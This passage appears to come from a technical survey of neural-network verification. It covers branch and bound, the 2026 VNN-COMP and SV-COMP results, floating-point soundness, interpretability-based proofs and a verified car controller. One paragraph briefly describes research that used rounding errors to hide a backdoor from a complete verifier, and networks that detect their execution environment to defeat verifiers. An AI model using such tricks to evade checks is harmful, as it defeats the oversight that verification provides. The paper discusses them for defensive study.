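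Intervals can also describe a network's weights. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) gives every weight a range and calculates a minimum accuracy, on a given set of examples, that is guaranteed for every network within those ranges. Developers can then retrain the network without losing the guarantee, as long as every weight stays in its range. Uncertain weights make exact verification harder, but interval analysis still takes only one pass. If the guaranteed minimum is too low, developers don't know whether a permitted update could actually lower accuracy that much or whether the bounds are too loose.

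## Competition results: how much decidability helps in practice

The questions that verifiers usually face about ReLU networks are decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always find the exact answer. Two yearly competitions provide the most systematic data on how often tools find answers within minutes. VNN-COMP compares verifiers for neural networks, and SV-COMP compares verifiers for software, where no complete method can exist. The evidence is observational because the organisers run the tools on networks and programs that other people chose to submit.

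### Branch and bound

The best tools in the latest network competition combined linear bounds with a method called *branch and bound*, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In outline, it works like this:

1. Compute bounds on the output for the whole set of allowed inputs. If they rule out a violation, the property is proved.
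2. Otherwise, run the network on some promising inputs. If one of them violates the specification, the property is refuted.
3. Otherwise, split the problem into two smaller ones and start again with each.

The previous section's network for computing the larger of two numbers needs only one split. Its output is x₂ + max(0, x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2. Linear bounds only show that it is at most 1.5, so they fail to prove the property even though no counterexample exists. Splitting on whether the ReLU unit is on or off gives two cases. The output is x₁ when the unit is on and x₂ when it is off, and both are at most 1, which completes the proof.

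Given unlimited time, this method always finds the answer for a ReLU network. Each split fixes the state of one more unit, so after at most n splits, a branch has all n units fixed and a single linear program can decide it. In the worst case there are 2<sup>n</sup> such programs, but good bounds can close most branches long before all their units are fixed.

A verifier can also split the range of an input, which divides the input region into smaller boxes. As the boxes shrink, the bounds approach the true outputs, so the method ends unless the worst output lies exactly on the specification's limit. PyRAT, a French verifier based on abstract interpretation, splits inputs on small networks, which often have few inputs, and splits units on larger ones.

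### ACAS Xu

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks are the oldest benchmark in the field, as Cordeiro and colleagues note. There are 45 networks, each with about 13,000 weights and biases. Each network computes a score for five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

The engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software wrote nine properties for these networks. VNN-COMP uses ten, checking four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. In the first experiments, answers took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT proved each of the first 45 in less than three seconds.

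The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. A failure does not always indicate a design fault, because Katz and colleagues originally tested some of the properties on fewer networks. But every failure comes with five numbers describing a specific encounter between two aircraft, so an engineer can judge whether the failure matters.

### The network competition in 2026

The competition has grown quickly. In 2025, eight teams took part and the main track had 16 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the organisers evaluated 13 tools, and the main track had 24 benchmarks with 467 networks and 3,373 questions. The time limit averaged 141 seconds per question. A tool earned 10 points for a right answer, lost 150 for a wrong one, and got zero for "don't know".

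The winner was α,β-CROWN, developed by academics in the United States and Germany. The table gives its results on seven benchmarks and in total. The time limit listed is an average where the limit varied or the proposers gave only a total.

| Benchmark | Weights and biases | Time limit | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 s | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
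| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Logical formulas (SAT ReLU) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 s | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs, 200 classes (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 s | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
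| Large photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All 24 benchmarks | 100 to 138 million | 141 s | 3,373 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 208 |

The total leaves out one question on which α,β-CROWN received a penalty. α,β-CROWN answered 94% of the questions correctly, and 200 of the 208 it left undecided concern image classifiers.

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, partly because some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller, yet 77 of their 200 properties remained undecided. These transformers contain the softmax function, which is curved, so fixing the states of ReLU units does not make them linear.

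The ReluSplitter benchmark makes properties harder to prove without changing the function a network computes. Given a network and a property, it builds another network that computes the same function but has more units that can switch between on and off. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. α,β-CROWN still answered all 120 questions in this benchmark.

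The SAT ReLU benchmark uses networks that encode random logical formulas, much like the clause-counting network from the theory of fixed networks. Four tools answered all 100 questions. The formulas have at most 100 variables, so running time could still grow exponentially on larger ones.

Different complete verifiers also run out of time on different questions. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV* points out that in the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many questions that the other could not.

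Vibecheck took second place in 2026, with 3,108 correct answers and no penalties. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

#### Wrong answers

Some tools received many penalties. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94, and nnenum had 58. Agate had 955, partly because a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. These figures include penalties for missing or invalid counterexamples, so we cannot tell from them how many false properties the tools reported as proved.

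The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network once. A wrong proof is much harder to notice, since they usually don't know the right answer and penalise a proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. For example, SobolBox estimates a network's range of outputs from samples and optimisation, and its developer says that its positive verdicts are unsound. It still received credit for 204 proofs and only two penalties.

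The vision transformer results are open to a similar doubt. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner, and received full points. The benchmark's proposers had removed the properties for which they found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may all be correct, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks.

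Two of the benchmarks address this problem. SAT ReLU uses instances whose correct answers are known in advance, and SoundnessBench includes counterexamples planted where the usual search is unlikely to find them. Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require a checkable proof for each positive verdict.

### The software competition in 2026

SV-COMP 2026 had 36,402 tasks about C programs, each with a limit of 15 minutes of processor time (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). For many of these tasks, a verifier receives points only if it supports its verdict with a *witness* that another tool confirms, such as invariants for a correct program or a description of a run that leads to an error. In 2026, the organisers reduced the time for confirming a correctness witness from 15 to 5 minutes, to encourage witnesses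 that are much easier to check than the original task was to solve.

A correct proof earns 2 points and a correctly reported error earns 1. A false alarm costs 16 points and a wrong proof costs 32. Unlike the network competition, SV-COMP has an expected answer for each task, so it can recognise a wrong proof even if no other tool refutes it. These are the winners in the six categories:

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | False alarms | Wrong proofs |
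|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution never reaches an error location | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 2 | 0 |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 0 | 2 |
| Concurrent programs | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 1 | 3 |
| No integer overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 0 | 0 |
| Termination | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 1 | 0 |
| Software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 0 | 0 |

In the termination category, tools must determine whether programs always stop, a problem closely related to the halting problem. No algorithm can do this for every program, but PROTON answered correctly for 83% of the programs in the category. Even the winner solved fewer than half of the tasks in the last category, many of which come from widely used software, including Linux device drivers and the command-line tools in BusyBox.

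UAutomizer ranked first across all the C tasks, solving 45% of them. It gave 10 wrong answers and 736 right ones that no other tool confirmed, and had no usable answer for 52% of the tasks. CPAchecker solved 59% of the tasks but came second, because the scoring weights the categories equally and gives more points for a proof than for finding an error. It gave 4 wrong answers and had no usable answer for 38% of the tasks.

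*ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a software verifier of the same name, whose design shows one way such verifiers can fail. ESBMC follows a program for k steps and uses a solver to check whether any run of that length violates the specification. To prove that longer runs are safe too, it uses *k-induction*. If the first k steps are safe, and k safe steps in a row always lead to another safe one, then every step is safe.

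The loop from the theory section increases x and y together until x reaches an input n, then asserts that y equals n. The k-induction argument also has to consider states that never occur, such as x = n − k and y = 0. From that state, the loop makes k passes without a violation and ends with y = k, which violates the assertion if n is larger than k. The argument therefore fails for every k, and if n has no upper limit, a verifier that keeps increasing k never stops. Adding the invariant x = y would solve the problem, but a person or a tool has to find it. Branch and bound on a ReLU network cannot get stuck in this way, because the network has only finitely many units to split on.

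### Why the percentages are not comparable

Much of the difference between 94% for networks and 45% or 59% for programs could come from the choice of questions, so these figures don't show that networks are easier to verify. The sentence classifiers supplied almost a third of the questions in the network competition, and α,β-CROWN answered all of them. Without those questions, its share falls to 91%. The CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet benchmarks, on the other hand, are artificially hard, because their proposers removed the images for which simple linear bounds already gave a proof. The participants also vote on which benchmarks count in the main track, and most teams may adjust their tools to each benchmark.

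Programs and networks also have no common measure of size. A short program can have a loop that runs a billion times, while a network with 138 million weights uses each weight a limited and known number of times. The sentence classifiers have only 128 hidden units.

The properties being verified also differ. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) observe in *The CAISAR Platform* that research on verifying machine learning has concentrated on local robustness. A robustness proof covers a small region around one input, whereas a proof of memory safety usually covers every run of a program. Proving robustness around one photograph is closer to proving that a program without loops behaves well for inputs near a particular value.

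Some network benchmarks require properties to hold beyond the neighborhood of particular examples. In cersyve, small networks serve as safety certificates for control systems, and the properties must hold for every state within given limits. α,β-CROWN proved 6 of these 12 properties and refuted the other 6. But the networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 weights and biases, and the systems have two to six state variables.

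### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Most of these verdicts concern a network that computes with exact real numbers. As Alberti and colleagues point out, an actual network computes with floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits. The difference can invalidate a proof. Take two ReLU units in a row:

$$h = \max(0,\; x + 10^8), \qquad y = \max(0,\; h - 10^8).$$

In exact arithmetic, y equals x for every nonnegative x, so a verifier can prove that y is at least ½ whenever x lies between 1 and 2. But near 10<sup>8</sup>, the common 32-bit format can represent only multiples of 8, so the computer rounds x + 10<sup>8</sup> to 10<sup>8</sup> and computes y as 0. The running network therefore violates the proven property for every input in the range.

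The order of operations also affects the result. Suppose a unit adds x, 10<sup>8</sup> and −10<sup>8</sup>. Adding from left to right in 32-bit arithmetic gives 0, but adding the two large numbers first gives x. Software libraries choose the order to suit the hardware, so the same network can give different results on different machines.

Trained networks rarely have weights this extreme, and their rounding errors are usually tiny. But even a tiny error can matter when an input lies very close to the border between two classes, and an attacker can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that disproved robustness claims a complete verifier had made about trained networks. Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, used rounding errors to hide a backdoor from such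 a verifier. A very small random change to the weights defeated their particular attack.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) extends the problem to the machine that runs the network. The paper's networks detect features of that environment, such as the order and precision of operations, and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier in the study gave wrong results for these networks. Even a verifier that allows for its own rounding errors can fail, because correct bounds on the exact output may not contain the output that a particular machine computes.

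VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of rounding. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated a specification only within a small tolerance, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. Now the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still depend on the details of the computation.

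Astrée had to solve this problem for aircraft software, and its ellipses include an allowance for rounding. The task was easier in one respect, since the source code of a control program fixes the order of its calculations. For a network, an analyser could allow for every possible order. If a unit adds n products wᵢxᵢ, the rounding error is at most about

$$n\,u \sum_i |w_i x_i|, \qquad u \approx 6 \times 10^{-8}\ \text{for 32-bit numbers},$$

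whatever the order, provided no number becomes too large or too small for the format. For 1,000 products whose sizes add up to 100, this is about 0.006. The analyser would have to add such an allowance in every layer, which loosens the bounds.

It would also lose completeness. If the exact output is closer to the limit than the total allowance, further splitting can't settle the question, and the analyser has to return "don't know". Questions about the rounded network are still decidable in principle, but an exact answer requires a model of every rounding step on the machine in use. PyRAT's developers say that its bounds remain sound for floating-point arithmetic on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for its faster analysis on graphics processors.

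### What splitting adds

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry in VNN-COMP, gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples and then computes linear bounds, but never splits. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The comparison is unfair to SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor and could not prove anything on the benchmarks whose proposers had removed the easy cases. Still, it suggests that an ordinary search finds most of the known counterexamples, and that splitting helps more with proofs than with counterexamples.

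The competition rewards fast splitting, not the guarantee that splitting eventually ends. On ACAS Xu, the guarantee and the practice agree, because the tools reach an answer to every question. On larger image classifiers they can be far apart, even when developers have trained the networks for verification. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed a benchmark of such networks, gave α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, at ε = 2/255:

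| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Seven wider layers | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network classifies more unaltered images correctly but has a lower certified accuracy. If all its undecided cases turned out to be robust, its certified accuracy would rise to 74.61%, while the narrower network's could reach at most 72.62%. So although the question is decidable, it is still unknown after 1,000 seconds per image which network is robust on more images, and a developer has to choose between them without knowing.

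## Experiments with proofs built on reverse-engineered networks

Certified training changes a network's weights to make the network easier to verify. Other researchers keep the weights from ordinary training and look for facts about them that could shorten a proof, as invariants do for software.

In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Gopinath, Converse and colleagues extracted properties of the form "whenever these units are on and those are off, the network chooses this class" from networks that classify handwritten digits and from ACAS Xu networks. They used these properties to simplify proofs. Like a loop invariant, such a property is exact and divides a proof into smaller parts, but it covers only the inputs that share the activation pattern.

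A proof about all inputs needs a reason that applies across many patterns. *Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to find such reasons by reverse-engineering a network's weights into an algorithm that people can understand. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether this understanding makes proofs shorter.

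### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one layer and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of the 64<sup>4</sup> (about 17 million) possible sequences. They aimed to prove a lower bound on this accuracy. Unlike local robustness, accuracy is a property of the whole network, and here it has a complete specification because the largest of four numbers is easy to define.

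A transformer combines its inputs through *attention*. Let q be the last number in the sequence. The network computes a score a(q, t) for each number t and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If we multiply out the weight matrices and ignore the small effects of the numbers' positions, the total for a possible answer j is

$$s_j = D(q, j) + \sum_i w_i\, C(t_i, j), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a(q,\,t_i)}}{\sum_k e^{a(q,\,t_k)}}.$$

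Here a, C and D are tables with 64 × 64 entries each. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

Gross and colleagues found that in one of the networks, the attention score hardly depends on q and rises by about 1.24 when t rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. In the sequence 5, 9, 7, 3, the 9 gets 92% of the weight. Table C then copies the number with the most weight, because in almost every row t the largest entry is in column t. Table D has little effect. Measurements confirmed that the other 150 networks work the same way.

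### From the mechanism to a shorter proof

Each proof combines a general theorem with a calculation. The theorem states that, for any network of this design, the calculation's result never exceeds the network's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues then run the calculation on a particular network, and the record of that run completes the proof. They devised 102 such calculations and measured each proof's length by its number of arithmetic operations.

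The simplest calculation runs the network on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2<sup>47</sup> operations.

A much shorter proof uses the way attention adds up contributions. Let m be the largest number in the sequence. The network gives the right answer if, for every wrong answer j,

$$\sum_i e^{a(q,\,t_i)}\,\bigl(C(t_i, j) - C(t_i, m) + D(q, j) - D(q, m)\bigr) < 0.$$

For a given q, m and j, each number in the sequence adds its own term to a sum. In the sequence 5, 9, 7, 3, either replacing the 5 with a 7 or replacing the 7 with a 5 does not lower the sum. So if the network is right on both 7, 9, 7, 3 and 5, 9, 5, 3, it is also right on 5, 9, 7, 3. It is therefore enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers. The proof also assumes the worst order of the numbers, which loses some accuracy. It is called cubic because its length grows with the cube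 of the number of possible values, which is 64 here.

To avoid checking every combination of three numbers, the sub-cubic proofs also use the fact that larger numbers get more weight. A number four below the maximum gets only about 1/140 of the maximum's weight, so its exact effect on the totals rarely matters. The proofs can treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume that each has the same effect as the worst of them.

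Taking the worst case for each part of a calculation separately can give a bound far below the true minimum. Suppose one part contributes y and another −y, where y lies between 0 and 63. Their sum is always 0, but adding their separate minimums gives −63. Gross and colleagues reduce this gap by moving the average of one part into the other before taking minimums, which works well if the first part varies little around its average. The table includes a version without this step.

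| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% | 2<sup>30</sup> |
| Cubic | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% | 2<sup>14</sup> |
| Sub-cubic | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% | 2<sup>13</sup> |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2<sup>21</sup> | 34.9% | 2<sup>13</sup> |

The last column gives the researchers' measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained, called *unexplained dimensionality*. It is the number of values someone would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure the proof assumes were exactly right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output values for each of 64<sup>4</sup> sequences, or 2<sup>30</sup> values in total. The cubic proof needs little more than the three tables. Across the 102 strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained.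 Some of this correlation is built into the measure, because a proof with fewer values to go through will usually be shorter.

The advantage over brute force grows with the length of the sequence. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2<sup>148</sup> operations. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and certifies 88.4%.

Random testing, however, is more informative than the proof about a network's average accuracy. Ten thousand random sequences are enough to estimate any network's accuracy to within two percentage points with 99.9% confidence. Gross and colleagues themselves used sampling to estimate that the networks for 20 numbers are right 99.5% of the time. Unlike sampling, the proof also identifies untested sequences on which the network is certain to be right.

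### Small errors without known structure

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices, and it is very nearly the product of two simple lists of numbers. Its main component is about 620 times as large as the next. A proof can avoid multiplying the matrices out by splitting each one into a simple part and a small remainder, but it then needs an upper limit on the remainders' combined effect. Gross and colleagues name this as the main obstacle to shorter proofs.

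In one network, multiplying out the remainders shows that they change the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. For comparison, on this scale the score rises by about 7 when t rises by 1. Without multiplying all four together, the proof gets much looser limits:

| Method | Limit on the difference |
|---|---|
| Multiplying out all four remainders | 1.85 |
| Best method that avoids this | 5.67 |
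| Multiplying the largest stretching factor of each matrix | 43 |
| Fastest usable method, one pass through the matrices | 97 |
| Multiplying the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 |

The figure of 43 comes from assuming that all four matrices stretch the same direction most. In the actual network, these directions don't line up, but nobody knows a short reason why, so a sound proof has to allow for the worst combination. Similarly, if 1,000 unrelated errors are each 0.01 or −0.01, their total is typically about 0.3, but a proof based only on their sizes must allow for 10. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable description of why errors in a network don't build up.

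An invariant in software avoids this problem because it holds exactly. If every backward pointer in a seL4 list leads to the previous entry, a proof can use this fact repeatedly without introducing error. The designers wrote the code to preserve it. The claim that attention depends only on the size of the number is only approximately true of the transformers, because nothing in training required it to be exact. Each use of the claim adds an error term that the next step of the proof has to carry along.

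Gross and colleagues suggest replacing the worst-case assumption with an estimate of what typically happens. This would give much tighter figures, but the result would no longer be a sound proof, because someone could deliberately choose weights that make the errors add up.

### Modular addition and permutations

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies one-layer transformers with 512 ReLU units, trained to add two numbers a and b on a clock with 59 hours. Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent the numbers as angles and give each answer c a score built from terms like cos(k(a + b − c)), for a few values of k. The cosine is largest when c is the correct sum. But it was unclear how the ReLU units compute these terms.

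Yip and colleagues found that the units approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\bigl(0,\, \cos(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi)\bigr)\,\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi \;=\; \tfrac23\cos\bigl(k(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

Each unit has its own angle φ and contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. The curve's slope is limited, so a rectangle's position and width limit its error. Yip and colleagues added up these limits to get a bound for all inputs without running the network on any of them. For the main network they studied, the bound was 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on k, while the true error was 3% to 5%. Part of the gap arises because neighbouring rectangles that are too dense and too sparse partly cancel each other's errors, and the researchers knew no fast way to account for this. These figures cover only the ReLU layer and don't guarantee the whole network's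 accuracy.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, did obtain guarantees of accuracy. They trained 100 networks with one hidden layer to combine pairs of rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. They then constructed an idealised network that exactly follows their explanation of how the real one works. The ideal network is so symmetrical that running it once shows how it behaves on every input. Finally, they calculated how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal network scores the right answer above every other answer by more than this difference, the real network must choose it too.

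The proof took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.2 seconds for trying every input. It guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half, the guaranteed accuracy was close to 0%. In many of these failures, Wu and colleagues found that the network did not work as their explanation described. An earlier published explanation of such networks gave no useful guarantee for any of the 100. Its proponents had supported it by altering parts of a network and observing the effects, but Wu and colleagues got similar effects in a network that the explanation could not fit. Attempting a proof therefore tested the explanation more strictly than the usual experiments did.

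### Larger networks

People wrote all these proofs by hand for one task at a time. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls this the main bottleneck and outlines a way to produce proofs automatically. It uses a crosscoder, a second network that describes the values in all layers of the first as combinations of a few features. The test case was a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories. If the description of layer l − 1 is wrong by at most ε<sub>l−1</sub>, the error in the next layer satisfies

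$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where K<sub>l</sub> is the most that layer l can magnify a difference and δ<sub>l</sub> is the new error that the description adds. The bounds were informative within single layers of ReLU-like units, but useless for the whole model. Language models that write proofs could take over the manual work, but they would still need an explanation with smaller errors.

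Verifiers can also help to find explanations. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched small image classifiers for *circuits*, which are parts of a network that reproduce its behaviour on some task on their own. The usual method removes a part if the outputs stay nearly the same on sampled inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead removed a part only if the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove that the outputs stay close for every small change to the inputs. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the usual method's circuits passed this test, depending on the data set. The new method's circuits all passed by construction and were only slightly larger, but finding one took 3 to 50 minutes on average, compared with less than a second for the usual method. The guarantee holds only near the chosen inputs. The experiment also used verification to find explanations, so it doesn't show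 that explanations make verification easier.

Researchers usually interpret a large language model by studying a simpler stand-in for part of it. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) proved upper bounds on how much such stand-ins can differ from the layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, when someone replaces words with synonyms. The bounds were substantial and grew in later layers. Looseness in the bounds can't fully explain this growth, because the differences that attacks found grew too. Training one stand-in to be verifiable reduced its bound by about 90%. These results treat each layer separately, because verifiers cannot yet follow a set of inputs through the whole model.

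Some researchers avoid the problem by imposing readable structure in advance. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) studies transformers whose restricted design lets people extract the learned computation as Python code. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) describes replacing part of a trained transformer with a symbolic program that a solver can check.

### Whether there is always an explanation to find

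The experiments give some reason for optimism. Training produced the same mechanism in all 151 of Gross and colleagues' transformers, though nobody had designed it to do so. In networks for modular addition, the mechanism is regular enough to analyse mathematically, and *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised versions of these networks almost surely become perfectly accurate as the number of hidden units grows. But researchers chose these tasks because they have short exact solutions. Recognising a cat may have no such solution, and a network that recognises cats may contain thousands of weak regularities that no short proof can use.

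The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that funded Gross and colleagues' work, believes that explanations exist much more generally. *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an outrageous coincidence occurs in mathematics, there is a reason for it. ARC turns this into a conjecture about reversible circuits, which rearrange the strings of 3n bits. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. For n = 10, a random rearrangement would have about 1,000 inputs that do this on average, and the probability of having none is about e<sup>−1024</sup>.

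The conjecture is that some fast checker can recognise the reasons for this coincidence. Every circuit with the property must have a short piece of advice that makes the checker accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice can make it accept. ARC notes that if the checker had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

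Under this weaker requirement, the checker's approval is not a proof. A circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the rest with no apparent pattern has the property with a probability of about 37%. The checker must accept every such circuit that has the property, and may well accept others that look just like them but lack it. So even if the conjecture is true, it does not imply that short sound proofs about networks exist, and the co-NP-completeness of verification still gives reason to doubt that they always do.

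In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) propose testing a version of the idea on random neural networks. They prove that for certain kinds of units, a wide random network gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, so a striking pattern in its outputs would need an explanation. This holds for ReLU units shifted by a suitable constant, but not for ordinary ones.

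ARC does not expect people to understand its explanations, and they may not be short in the everyday sense. A reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes the hope that a network with a trillion weights has an explanation of roughly the same size that would help answer many different questions about the network. In 2025, ARC adopted the more concrete goal of predicting networks' outputs better than random sampling does, according to *Competing with sampling*. ARC also says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction if the no-coincidence conjecture turns out to be false.

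## Case studies of interactive proof for systems that contain a network

The proofs in the previous section required somebody to understand the network's weights. When a network is one component of a larger system, engineers can sometimes prove the system safe without this understanding. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a method in which a solver proves some property of the network, and a person uses a proof assistant to prove that any network with this property makes the whole system safe.

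### A car in a cross-wind

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a car on a straight road 6 metres wide. A cross-wind pushes the car sideways, and the wind's speed changes by at most 1 metre per time step from one step to the next. At every step, a sensor measures the car's distance from the middle of the road to within 0.25 metres. A small network receives the latest reading x and the previous reading y, and the controller built from it outputs a change c(x, y) in the car's sideways speed. The goal is to prove that the car never leaves the road.

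The proof consists of three lemmas:

1. The trained network satisfies a certain condition on its raw inputs and outputs. The solver Marabou proves this.
2. If a network satisfies that condition, the controller built from it satisfies |c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25 for all readings between −3.25 and 3.25 metres. A tool called Vehicle is responsible for this step.
3. Every controller that satisfies this inequality keeps the car on the road forever. A person proves this by induction.

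If the car keeps drifting at the same rate, the next reading will be about x + (x − y), which is 2x − y. The inequality requires the controller to cancel this predicted position to within 1.25 metres.

For the induction, let p be the car's position, v its own sideways speed and w the wind speed. If the wind doesn't change, the next position is p + v + w. This invariant is enough: p + v + w is at most 2 metres from the middle, p is at most 3 metres from the middle, and the latest reading is within 0.25 metres of p. It is true at the start if the car is in the middle with no sideways speed and no wind.

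Suppose the invariant is true at one step. The wind speed changes by at most 1, so the new position p′ is at most 3 metres from the middle, and the car is still on the road. The new reading x is within 0.25 metres of p′. Both readings therefore lie between −3.25 and 3.25, and the inequality applies. With the new speeds v′ and w′, the next predicted position is

$$p' + v' + w' = 2p' - p + c(x,y) = \bigl(c(x,y) + 2x - y\bigr) - 2(x - p') + (y - p).$$

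The three terms on the right have sizes of at most 1.25, 0.5 and 0.25, so their sum has size at most 2. The invariant therefore still holds after each step, and the car stays on the road for any number of steps. According to Daggitt and colleagues, tools that automatically track the set of reachable states through the loop rarely cover more than a few hundred steps.

This car doesn't need a network, because the formula c(x, y) = y − 2x satisfies the inequality exactly. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) call the car a toy example in *Vehicle*. A real controller would also have to avoid obstacles and reach a destination. They suggest designing systems so that people can verify the safety-critical properties while the network optimises everything else.

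### The embedding gap

The inequality is about metres, but the network receives numbers between 0 and 1. The software around it converts the readings into a = (x + 4)/8 and b = (y + 4)/8. The permitted range of −3.25 to 3.25 metres becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and if f is the network, the inequality becomes

$$2.75 < f(a,b) + 16a - 8b < 5.25.$$

This is the condition in the first lemma, and Marabou proves it by showing that no permitted a and b violate either side. An engineer who knows the car can judge whether the version in metres is right, but would probably not notice a wrong number in this version.

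Daggitt and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for the lack of a practical way to connect the two versions. Solvers for networks can't handle arbitrary conversion code, and in a proof assistant, a person would have to write out the condition on the raw inputs, which may number tens of thousands. Developers usually write the specification three times, for training, for the solver and for the proof assistant, and judge informally whether all three agree. With Vehicle, they write it once, in metres, together with the conversion. Vehicle then generates queries for the solver, code for the proof assistant and a loss function that penalises violations during training. Daggitt and colleagues used the proof assistant Agda to prove that the translations into solver queries and the loss function are correct, but they did not prove this for the translation into proof assistant code.

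The gap is easy to overlook because the conversion often happens outside the network. Alberti and colleagues point out that software commonly rescales inputs at run time, while the standard specification format describes only what happens after the rescaling. A proof can therefore be correct about the network but not apply to the system that uses it.

Discrete inputs cause another problem. Suppose a system encodes "no" as 0 and "yes" as 1. The network also accepts 0.97, which has no meaning. If the solver is restricted to 0 and 1, each such input can double the number of cases. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the usual solution is to allow every value from 0 to 1. This is sound, but the solver may then raise a false alarm by reporting a violation at 0.97, an input that can never occur.

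### An axiom in place of the weights

In the file that Vehicle generates for the proof assistant Rocq, the network is an unspecified function from two numbers to one number, and the property that Marabou proved is an axiom. The file does not include the network's weights. Daggitt and colleagues consider it impractical to load realistic networks into a proof assistant. According to their earlier paper, the largest network anyone had verified entirely inside one had a few hundred units.

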